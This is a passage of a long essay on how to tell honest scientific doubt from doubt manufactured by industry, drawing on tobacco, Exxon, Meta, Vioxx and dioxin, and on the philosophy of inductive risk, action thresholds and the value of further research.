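Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has studied how its products affect users' wellbeing. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave journalists internal research that included a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The reply was reasonable but limited. The survey recorded how girls believed Instagram affected them, which may differ from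 its actual effect.

In November 2025, court filings by school districts suing Meta and other companies described Project Mercury, an experiment that Meta began with the research firm Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. According to the filings, Meta ended the project and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One employee feared that keeping quiet would resemble how tobacco companies had handled their research. The plaintiffs say that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

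Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The flaw it named is real, since participants know whether they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But academic economists had already published a larger experiment that found a small improvement in wellbeing after four weeks without Facebook, so the result was plausible. Meta could have repeated the study with a better design, or published it with its objections.

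On March 24, 2026, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Meta disputed both verdicts. Neither jury had to decide whether Project Mercury was sound science. The Los Angeles case also concerned harm to one user, which is weak evidence of the average effect on millions of others.

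### What a gap proves

A memo shows what its author knew or suspected at the time, but to show that the company knew, researchers also have to find out who received it, whether they believed it, and whether they were still in charge when the company publicly said the opposite.

Black's briefing meets the first of these conditions unusually well because he gave it to Exxon's Management Committee. But it is poor evidence about the advertorials of 1997, which Mobil placed 20 years later. Mobil's own primer of 1995 is better evidence, though we would still need to know whether the people who approved the advertorials had read it. Raymond had less excuse in 2002, because Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's principal climate scientist, had helped write the IPCC report that Raymond was contradicting. Raymond may sincerely have believed that the report was wrong, but he told his audience what "we in ExxonMobil"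 believed, and Kheshgi, at least, had put his name to the opposite conclusion.

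## How can honest doubt be told from manufactured doubt?

Documents that reveal what a company believed usually come out years after the dispute, if at all. People who have to decide sooner can still examine the doubt itself. Some doubts imply a prediction that researchers can check, whatever the doubter's motives.

### Fisher's hidden trait

Ronald Fisher, who invented many of the statistical methods that medical researchers use, was the most distinguished scientist to reject the link between smoking and lung cancer. He was a smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, and Stolley (1991) suggests in *When Genius Errs* that both facts may have influenced him. But his objection was serious, regardless of his smoking or his consulting work.

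Fisher (1959) pointed out in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, a pamphlet of collected letters and essays, that smoking and lung cancer could be correlated without smoking causing the cancer. An early, unnoticed cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke. Or some people might have genes that dispose them both to smoke and to develop the disease.

Fisher also looked for evidence that genes influence smoking. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins only about half, so identical twins should have more similar habits if he was right. In German data on male twins, 24 percent of 51 identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51 percent of 31 fraternal pairs. A critic objected that identical twins may copy each other. Fisher then obtained British data that included 27 identical pairs separated at birth or soon after, and only four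 of these pairs differed.

This was good evidence that genes affect whether people smoke. But Fisher's explanation also required the same genes to cause lung cancer, and he had no evidence of that.

### Nine times as common

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered the skeptics' objections one by one. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes how they looked for cases where the rival explanations predicted different results. For example, the statistician Joseph Berkson had suggested that the cohort studies had accidentally enrolled unusually healthy nonsmokers. If so, the gap between smokers and nonsmokers should have narrowed as the effect of that selection wore off. Instead, the association between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger over time.

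Fisher's hidden trait was harder to answer because he had not said what it was. Cornfield's group worked out how common it would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a trait causes the cancer. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have the trait and *q* the share of nonsmokers who have it. Let *a* be the cancer risk of people with the trait and *b* the risk of people without it. Then:

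smokers' risk ÷ nonsmokers' risk = [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*] ÷ [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*]

This ratio is largest when *b* is zero, which means that only people with the trait get lung cancer. The equation then reduces to *p* ÷ *q*. Smokers had about nine times the risk of nonsmokers, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

In practice, the trait would have to be even more common. If 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of nonsmokers had it, and it multiplied the risk of cancer by 20, smokers would have only 6.2 times the risk of nonsmokers. Statisticians later showed that the trait must also multiply the risk by at least nine. If its links to smoking and cancer are equally strong, each ratio has to be about 17.5, by a formula that Leppälä (2023) reviews in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of nonsmokers, so no more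 than one nonsmoker in 60 could have the trait, even if every heavy smoker had it.

Researchers looked for candidates. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's coauthors, compared the personalities of smokers and nonsmokers. The neurotic trait most strongly linked to smoking was "very often" feeling like smashing things for no good reason. About 2 percent of smokers and 0.8 percent of nonsmokers gave that answer, according to Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*. The trait was therefore 2.6 times as common among smokers, far short of nine times.

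This did not prove that smoking causes cancer, because nobody can rule out traits that nobody has thought of. It did turn the vague possibility of such a trait into a demanding requirement that no known trait came close to meeting. The rise in lung cancer was also a problem for Fisher, because a population's genes change very little in a few decades. He replied that his theory was never meant to explain the rise, and that smoking could not explain it either, since smoking had increased more among women while lung cancer had increased more among men. But lung cancer takes decades to develop, and many of those women had not been smoking long.

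Later research also went against him. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* mentions a 1996 study of identical twins with different smoking habits, which found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked. In *Association of smoking and polygenic risk with the incidence of lung cancer*, among people with a low genetic risk, current smokers developed the disease at about 11 times the rate of those who had never smoked. Among people who had never smoked, the rate was not significantly higher in those with a high genetic risk than in those with a low one.

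Some gene variants affect both smoking and lung cancer, and one group of researchers has called Fisher "partially right". Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2016), in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, doubt that he was, because the researchers measured smoking only by cigarettes per day, and the genes might act by changing how much smoke people take in over a lifetime. In any case, Fisher's theory would require the variants to raise the risk of lung cancer in people who never smoke, and they do not.

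Cornfield's test is much less decisive when the association is weak. In one American study, smokers died of coronary artery disease at 1.7 times the rate of nonsmokers, and a trait 2.6 times as common among smokers could in principle explain that. Poole argues that Cornfield's group missed a second test. Bad temper was only 1.2 percentage points more common among smokers, while their risk of dying of heart disease during the study was 1.3 points higher. Even if bad temper had killed everyone who had it, it could not have explained the whole difference. Poole suspects that this oversight delayed agreement on heart disease, which the Surgeon General did not firmly attribute to smoking until 1979. So honest doubt that smoking causes heart disease could reasonably last longer than honest doubt that it causes lung cancer.

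### How true studies can mislead

Fisher's hypothesis was wrong, but a company can also create doubt using only accurate results. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model to test how well this works.

In the model, scientists choose between two actions. They know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, perhaps 55 percent of the time, but the scientists do not know whether it is better or worse than A. In the smoking dispute, A could stand for continuing to smoke and B for quitting. In each round, scientists who favor B test it and share their results with colleagues. They all then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They usually end up agreeing that B is better.

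Policymakers in the model don't run experiments. They start out skeptical of B and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that make B look worse than A. All the scientists do honest work, and the propagandist doesn't fabricate any results.

This can succeed because some studies will favor the wrong conclusion by chance. If B works 55 percent of the time, a scientist who tries it ten times has a 26 percent chance of seeing fewer than five successes. Suppose 20 scientists each run such a study and B succeeds in the expected 110 of their 200 trials. A policymaker who initially gave B a 25 percent chance of being better should be about 95 percent sure that it is after seeing all 20 studies. But about five of the studies will have had fewer than five successes, with perhaps 18 successes in their 50 trials combined. If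 the policymaker saw only those five and took them for all the evidence, that confidence would instead fall to about 2 percent.

Policymakers in the model are better off than that because they also hear from scientists directly. Even so, under many settings the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists, when B's advantage was larger, or when studies were bigger. With 100 trials per study, the chance of a misleading result falls to about 13 percent, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1 percent.

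More research does not always help. If policymakers consult a fixed number of scientists while the field grows, the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from, and the policymakers often end up worse informed. A long scientific debate can also favor the propagandist. This complicates the defense that more research is needed, because a company that asks for many small new studies may be asking for more material to select from.

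In a second version, the propagandist runs honest experiments but publishes only the convenient ones. Someone who can afford 1,000 trials could call each trial a separate study and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed, making B seem never to work. A single study of all 1,000 trials would almost certainly favor B. Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results is often more effective, cheaper and harder to detect than this approach.

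They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who always reports one study on each side. Policymakers still moved toward the truth, but never faster than if the journalist had picked two studies at random, and often much more slowly.

The model's policymakers are more trusting than real ones, since they never suspect that someone has selected the evidence. They can also count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist, and the propagandist had less influence when the researchers removed this double counting. The model shows that selective sharing can mislead people who reason well from what they see, but it cannot show how much of the delay over tobacco such sharing caused.

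Companies can also choose whom to fund, as the tobacco industry's research committee did when it supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer.

### Who paid for the review

A literature review should protect readers from selective sharing of evidence, because the reviewer is supposed to weigh all of it. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) tested this on 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors rated each review's quality without knowing who wrote it or what the researchers hoped to learn.

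Barnes and Bero compared 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). Industry ties were the only factor that predicted this conclusion after Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status.

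BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find passive smoking harmless. But 88 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The odds were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for those without, which gives a ratio of 94 before adjustment and 88 after. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The estimate of 88 is very imprecise because only two industry-linked reviews concluded otherwise.

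The study does not show that money changed anyone's mind, since the industry may have sought out scientists who already agreed with it. Either way, if nearly every reviewer an industry supports finds its product harmless, one more such review is very little evidence that it is. Readers often could not take this into account, because three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funders.

David Michaels, who ran OSHA under President Obama, goes further in *Mercenary Science*, arguing that people should discard reviews by scientists whose business is to supply the conclusions that sponsors need. That is reasonable when a review mainly contributes the author's judgment, which readers cannot easily check, but it would be a mistake to discard a specific argument or new data for the same reason. Fisher, for example, was a paid consultant, and the attempts to answer him improved the case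 against cigarettes.

### Tactics that honest people also use

Another approach is to look for tactics known from past campaigns. *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019) describes campaigns by cigarette makers, the coal industry, the sugar industry, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science. A later comparison of these cases lists 28 tactics. All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated or absolute language, and tried to influence government.

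The list is useful for deciding where to look, but all five cases were already well-known examples of manufactured doubt. It therefore shows what such campaigns have in common but not how often honest critics do the same things. Scientists routinely attack the design of studies, as David Edsall did in 1925 when he rightly rejected Robert Kehoe's comparison group for leaded gasoline. Environmental groups also recruit famous supporters and lobby governments.

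Some tactics are much stronger evidence of manufactured doubt than others. Suppressing a result, for example, is harder to explain innocently than holding a conference. An internal memo can establish intent, as when consultants working for the talc industry wrote, "Time to come up with more confusion!" during a campaign against a proposal to list talc contaminated with asbestos-like fibers as a cause of cancer.

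### When dissent does harm

Several philosophers have tried to define the kind of dissent that damages science. One proposal, which the historian Naomi Oreskes has defended, is to condemn dissenters who act in bad faith and who would lose money, or whose sponsors would, if people accepted the consensus. The philosopher Boaz Miller discusses this proposal and the objections to it.

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, offer an account that does not depend on motives. They hold that dissent from a hypothesis, such as that a chemical causes cancer, is harmful if it meets four conditions together:

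1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates the established standards of its field.
3. The research guards against errors that would hurt producers at the cost of more errors that would hurt the public.
4. Those two kinds of error fall largely on different people.

The third condition is about inductive risk. Researchers can make false positives rarer by accepting more false negatives. For example, some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics estrogen, used a strain of rats that is unusually insensitive to estrogen. This made false positives less likely but false negatives much more likely.

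Biddle and Leuschner think such dissent harms science as well as the public, because researchers have to spend time answering it and may become afraid to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allows. The four conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary, so dissent that fails one of them may still be harmful.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. One difficulty is that outsiders can rarely know a critic's motives. Fisher liked smoking, took the industry's money and distrusted public health campaigns, but he also cared a great deal about valid inference, and nobody can say how much each influenced his position. Another is that a dishonest critic may still find a real error.

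They also worry that such criteria can silence good critics. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson told specialists in lead poisoning that what they called normal was contamination, and a rule against breaking a field's conventions would have counted against him. Biddle and Leuschner's full set of conditions would not have, since he was not protecting producers at the public's expense. But someone has to decide what the established standards are, and Kehoe was one of the people who set them for lead.

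Their third objection is that many apparent disputes about science are disputes about values. Two people may agree that a chemical probably causes a few cancers and still disagree about whether its benefits justify them. If one attacks the cancer studies instead of defending the benefits, better studies will not end the argument, and calling that person antiscientific will keep the two from discussing whether the benefits justify the cancers. De Melo-Martín and Intemann warn that campaigns against dissent could make matters worse for reasons like these.

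These objections are strong reasons against using the criteria to decide who may publish, but weaker reasons against a regulator using them to decide how much weight to give a study. A regulator who discounts the bisphenol A experiments because of the choice of rat does not stop anyone from publishing, and the company can respond by repeating the work with a more sensitive strain.

### Four practical tests

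Outsiders can ask four questions about a company's conduct without guessing at its motives.

One sign of honest doubt is that the company has said what result would change its mind. Kehoe's promise about leaded gasoline was too vague to meet this test. A more useful promise would name the kind of study, the size of the effect and the action that would follow, all before the results came in. A company that raises a new objection each time researchers answer the last one has in effect said that no result would change its mind.

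One test is whether a company publishes findings that hurt it. Exxon did well on this test in scientific journals, but not in its advertising. The absence of bad news from the Saranac Laboratory meant very little, because the asbestos companies could veto publication. Companies can make an absence of bad news more informative by registering each study publicly before it starts, since outsiders can then see which results are missing.

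One test is whether the company will pay for a study that could settle the matter. A trial around 2000 found that patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx had more than twice as many heart attacks as those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Either Vioxx was dangerous or naproxen was remarkably good for the heart. Scientists paid by Merck favored the second explanation, although, as Michaels points out, no known drug protects the heart that well. Comparing Vioxx with a placebo could show which explanation was right, and a later trial that did this showed that Vioxx was the problem. To its credit, Merck sponsored that trial and withdrew the drug in 2004, but it had kept selling Vioxx for years in the meantime.

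How much a company spends on research is a poor guide to whether its doubt is honest. Cigarette makers spent a great deal on studies that could not have shown whether smoking causes cancer. Michaels proposes requiring companies to pay for safety studies but have no part in setting the questions, choosing the researchers or methods, or reporting the results.

One test is whether doubters hold evidence of safety to the same standard as evidence of harm. Defenders of chrysotile asbestos have relied on five-day rat experiments while dismissing studies of people who had worked with it for years. Michaels describes a similar case in which the American Petroleum Institute hired consultants to answer a government study linking low levels of benzene to leukemia. The consultants produced higher estimates of the workers' past exposure, which made benzene look less potent. Critics pointed out that exposures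 that high would have poisoned many of the workers, which the consultants could have checked themselves.

Fisher does well on the first two tests, because he said what kind of evidence would bear on his own theory, looked for it and published what he found. He does badly on the last. He would not accept many studies linking smoking to cancer, because they showed only an association. But in Doll and Hill's first study, the men with lung cancer reported inhaling somewhat less often than other patients who smoked similar amounts, and Fisher wrote that even equal cancer rates among inhalers and noninhalers would be "a fair knock-out" for the theory that smoking causes cancer. He was willing to reject that theory because of one surprising association, based on patients' own reports, even though he did not think all the others together could establish it.

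A company may have an innocent reason for failing some of these tests. A small firm may not be able to afford a large trial, and some results contain trade secrets. A double standard is harder to excuse, because applying the same standard to both kinds of evidence costs nothing.

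## How strong must evidence of a hazard be before someone should act?

Honest people who agree on the evidence about a product can still disagree about whether to restrict it. Evidence never makes a harm completely certain, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, not only when they choose what to study. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, he wrote, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. We want much more evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of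 belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

Carl Hempel, another philosopher, later gave the chance of such an error its name, *inductive risk*.

### Could scientists leave the decision to others?

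Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the whole batch is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the batch for everybody, it may serve one of them badly. Always using the stricter standard does not help, because the vet would lose a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey thought the laboratory should report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use it.

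Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He has a point, since a person can be fairly confident of rain without first deciding how confident to be. But a scientist who has to report a number still has to decide when the estimate is good enough, and Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious to his own view. He also conceded that scientists rarely attach probabilities to their hypotheses. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws.

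In a 1960 reply to Rudner, Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but distinguished accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, explains that for Levi a person can accept a hypothesis without having any practical aim. The rules of scientific inference might set how probable the hypothesis has to be, and a scientist committed to those rules would need no further value judgment. Levi left open whether the rules would set the same minimum for every scientist. His 1962 paper, *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, addressed the claim that modern statistics reduces accepting a hypothesis to acting on it. Audi sides with Levi and returns to Rudner's example of a drug. A scientist can accept that the drug is not toxic, plan to test it further, and still oppose putting it into general use.

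Jeffrey's and Levi's replies weaken Rudner's conclusion about scientists, but neither helps a company that wants to keep selling a suspect product. If Jeffrey is right, a regulator needs to know the probability of harm, which a statement that harm is "not established" leaves out. Under Levi's view, a hypothesis can be a good reason to act even when it falls short of what science requires for acceptance. Companies that call for more research before anyone acts are applying the standard for scientific acceptance to a decision about action, and both philosophers kept the two separate.

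### The action threshold

Jeffrey used a standard rule for rational choice, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. The same rule gives the probability of harm above which restricting a product is better than leaving it alone.

Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful. Let *C* be the cost of restricting it needlessly, and *H* the cost of failing to restrict it if it is harmful. Restriction is a mistake only if the product is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Leaving the product alone is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is *pH*. Restriction is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

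*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. If a needless restriction does 1 unit of harm and failing to restrict a harmful product does 19, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5 percent. Any unit works, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms.

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill reasoned similarly, without algebra. In his 1965 lecture, he warned against ignoring existing knowledge or deciding "to postpone the action that it appears to demand" (quoted in Rosner 2015). He added that different actions need different amounts of evidence. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing an oil that probably caused cancer among factory workers. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, fats or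 sugar that they enjoyed.

Weaker measures usually have lower thresholds. Suppose a ban costs 1 if the product is harmless, and a warning label costs 0.1 but prevents only half the harm. The label is better than doing nothing once the probability of harm passes about 1 percent. A ban is better than doing nothing at about 5 percent, but it is better than the label only at about 9 percent, because the label already prevents half the harm. Evidence too weak for a ban can therefore be more than enough for a warning, as it was with aspirin and Reye's syndrome.

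Someone who demands near certainty before any restriction is also judging how bad each possible mistake would be. Requiring 95 percent certainty that a product is harmful makes sense only if restricting it needlessly is 19 times as bad as leaving a harmful product on sale. That could be true of withdrawing a vaccine during an epidemic, but it is hard to believe of putting a warning label on a cigarette packet. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, given cases like the vaccine, but his description fits the tobacco industry well.

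The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a company would bear the whole cost of a needless restriction but only 5 percent of the harm its product might do, with the rest falling on customers and neighbors. If the total harm is 19 times the cost of the restriction, the company's share is 0.95 times that cost, so its threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95), or about 51 percent. If it bore only 1 percent of the harm, its threshold would be about 84 percent.

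Now suppose the company and a regulator agree that the product has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. Society's expected loss is 5.7 if the product stays on sale and 0.7 if it is restricted. The company's expected loss is about 0.3 if the product stays on sale and 0.7 if it is restricted. The regulator should therefore restrict the product, while the company does better by selling it, although neither has misread the evidence. More research would not resolve their disagreement over what to do if it left both estimates at 30 percent.

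An executive in this position can sincerely say that the evidence is not strong enough, meaning not strong enough to justify the company's loss. The public will probably take this as a statement about the science. People on the other side can have distorted thresholds too. A neighbor who breathes a factory's fumes but never buys its products bears some of the harm and almost none of the cost of closing it, so may want it closed on very slight suspicion.

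### Why a 5 percent significance level is something else

The 5 percent threshold in the example happens to match the most common standard for statistical significance, but the two apply to different probabilities. A result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if, with a harmless product, chance would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5 percent of the time. The action threshold applies to the probability that the product is harmful, given all the evidence.

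Rudner wrote that a researcher who uses the 5 percent level will be wrong one time in twenty over the long run, but 5 percent is the rate of false positives among harmless products only. How often a significant result is wrong also depends on how many of the products tested are harmful and how well the studies detect harm.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 chemicals at the 5 percent significance level, and 100 of the chemicals are harmful. Small studies detect a fifth of the harmful ones, and large studies detect four-fifths.

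| | Small studies | Large studies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chemicals with a significant result | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless chemicals with a significant result | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance of harm after a significant result | 31% | 64% |
| Chance of harm after a non-significant result | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Before any study, each chemical had a 10 percent chance of being harmful. A non-significant result from a small study lowers that chance only to 8.6 percent, so a regulator whose threshold for action is 5 percent should still restrict the chemical. The same result from a large study lowers the chance to 2.3 percent, which is a good reason not to restrict it.

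A statistically significant result does not automatically justify action either. If a needless ban would do as much damage as a missed harm, the hazard should be at least 50 percent likely to be real before someone acts, and a significant result from one of the small studies leaves the probability well below that.

In his 1965 lecture, Hill warned about relying on significance tests. Thomley, in *Bradford Hill Criteria*, quotes him as saying that "no formal tests of significance" can answer the questions that matter in deciding whether one thing causes another. Hill thought such tests were useful reminders of the effects chance can produce.

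### Choices inside a study

Applying the action threshold requires a probability of harm, and Jeffrey wanted scientists to supply one without using their own values. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that they often cannot, because they have to weigh the consequences of error long before they reach a conclusion.

The significance level is one such choice. In a study of fixed size, a stricter level produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. For a suspected poison, false negatives lead to weaker regulation and more illness, while false positives impose needless costs on industry. Researchers can reduce both kinds of error by studying more animals, but that is expensive. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats, with 50 at each of three doses and 50 undosed.

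Such a study cannot detect a dose that gives cancer to an extra 1 percent of rats. If about 10 percent of undosed rats develop tumors, researchers would need roughly 15,000 rats in each group for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. At the same price per rat, two groups of that size would cost about $450 million. Yet a regulator cannot ignore an effect that small, because an extra 1 percent of ten million people is 100,000 cases.

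Douglas's main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic by-product of paper bleaching and other industrial processes. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published it in 1978, after dosing rats for two years and examining slides of their livers. A pathologist reread the slides for the EPA in 1980, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave very different numbers of female rats with liver tumors:

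| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The 1990 team used newer criteria, but its members still disagreed about how to classify the slides and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their reading. All three readings found significantly more tumors at the two higher doses, so the dispute was about how dangerous dioxin is, not whether it can cause tumors in rats.

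A pathologist will miss some tumors by calling every doubtful slide harmless, or report too many by calling every one a tumor. Hiding which rats received the chemical usually helps, because any bias then affects dosed and undosed rats equally. It could not fully work in this case because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could recognize those slides, which included most of the doubtful ones. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider how each kind of error would affect public health and industry.

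Scientists also had to decide whether to assume that dioxin has a safe dose. At the lowest dose, rats had no more tumors than undosed rats, either because that dose is safe or because 50 rats are too few to reveal a small effect. At the higher doses, nearly all the livers with tumors also showed signs of poisoning, which suggested that liver damage caused the tumors and that a low enough dose would not cause this damage. But dioxin promotes tumors in other organs too, so the poisoning may not have been the cause. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as the United States, which did not assume one.

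Douglas does not think values can replace evidence. Wanting a chemical to be harmless is no reason to believe it is. But her argument gives a company's scientists more discretion than she might like. A pathologist at Dow who sincerely thought needless regulation was the worse error could have called the doubtful slides harmless and claimed to be doing what she recommends. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the pathologist had made that judgment or had just seen what an employer hoped to see.

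### Saying less

Betz (*In defence of the value free ideal*, 2013) thinks scientists can avoid such choices by making weaker claims. He wants them to do so because experts who build their own values into their findings are partly deciding what society should aim for, which he sees as a job for elected institutions.

Betz thinks the dioxin researchers could have worked through every reading of the slides, significance level and assumption about a safe dose, and reported the range of results, rather than choosing one of each. When scientists know very little, he thinks they should say frankly which consequences they can rule out and which remain possible, and let politicians decide how much risk to take. He points to the IPCC's guidance for its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from processes that scientists barely understand to variables with a full probability distribution,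 and recommends a kind of statement for each.

Douglas objected in a later book that even a statement of uncertainty might be wrong, so a scientist must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic, which nobody questions when making policy.

That answer works, but Elliott points out in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that a hedged claim such as "this chemical might possibly be carcinogenic" is of little use to anyone who has to regulate the chemical. Deciding how far to hedge is therefore a value judgment too. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) likewise argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Steele reaches the same conclusion about scientists who advise governments in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes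 value judgments*.

The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. A scientist whose best estimate is between 85 and 95 percent can safely write "likely", but readers may then underestimate the danger. Writing "very likely" would give readers more information, but it would be wrong if the probability were below 90 percent.

An uncertain estimate is enough to make a decision when every probability in its range would lead to the same one. For example, a regulator that restricts products with more than a 5 percent probability of harm can justify a restriction even if scientists can say only that the probability is between 10 and 60 percent. If the range is 1 to 60 percent, the regulator does not know whether the product exceeds the threshold, and the statement "it may cause cancer" is consistent with both possibilities.

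Betz is therefore right about large, visible choices, such as whether to assume that a safe dose exists, which scientists can describe and leave to others, but Douglas is right about many of the small ones. Scientists can't report the result of every possible judgment about every slide, so they will sometimes have to decide for themselves which error they would rather risk. They can at least publish the slides and say how they treated the doubtful ones.

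### Unknown probabilities and unwilling victims

Sometimes nobody can give even a useful range for the probability. Jeffrey noted that the leading school of statisticians in his day thought many hypotheses had no justifiable probability. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed a rule that needs no probability, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, restricting the product risks a loss of at most 1, and leaving it alone risks a loss of up to 19, so Wald's rule favors restriction even if everyone thinks the chance of harm is one in a million.

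Jeffrey called the rule a "counsel of extreme conservatism" because it treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much damage as possible. He accepted that such caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when. A better approach is usually to ask how probable the hazard must be to justify acting, and whether any reasonable person could think it less probable than that. People who disagree about the probability may still agree that it is above one in 10,000, even if they can't agree that it is above 20 percent.

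Insisting on strong evidence also favors products whose harms are difficult to study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this point about AI, whose effects on society are difficult to predict in a laboratory. A regulator who acts only on strong evidence will neglect harms that are difficult to study, even when they are as likely and serious as harms that are easier to measure.

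The formula also adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. Drivers saved money on leaded gasoline, while children who had no say breathed the lead. Under the formula, large enough savings would outweigh the damage to the children. The result would be the same if the harm fell on informed adults who had chosen to take the risk, although most people would see an important difference.

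One response is to give more weight to harm to people who did not consent. If that harm counts double, *H* rises from 19 to 38 and the threshold falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. But someone who thinks cheaper fuel can never justify poisoning a child will reject any such weight, because a large enough saving would still outweigh the harm.

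## When is it right to wait for more research?

A regulator can use the action threshold to decide what to do on today's evidence. But a regulator who acts today may ban a harmless product, or approve a harmful one, when a short study would have prevented the mistake. Companies that ask for more research are therefore sometimes right. Even then, someone has to decide whether the product stays on sale while the research continues.

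### What a study is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by carrying out a study before deciding. The first figure in the calculation is the expected result of the best decision on present evidence. The second is the average result of the best response to each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is. The difference between them is the most the study is worth paying for.

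Suppose a product brings a benefit of 10 a year and, if harmful, does damage of 100 a year. People would use it for 20 years, and a two-year study would show for certain whether it is harmful.

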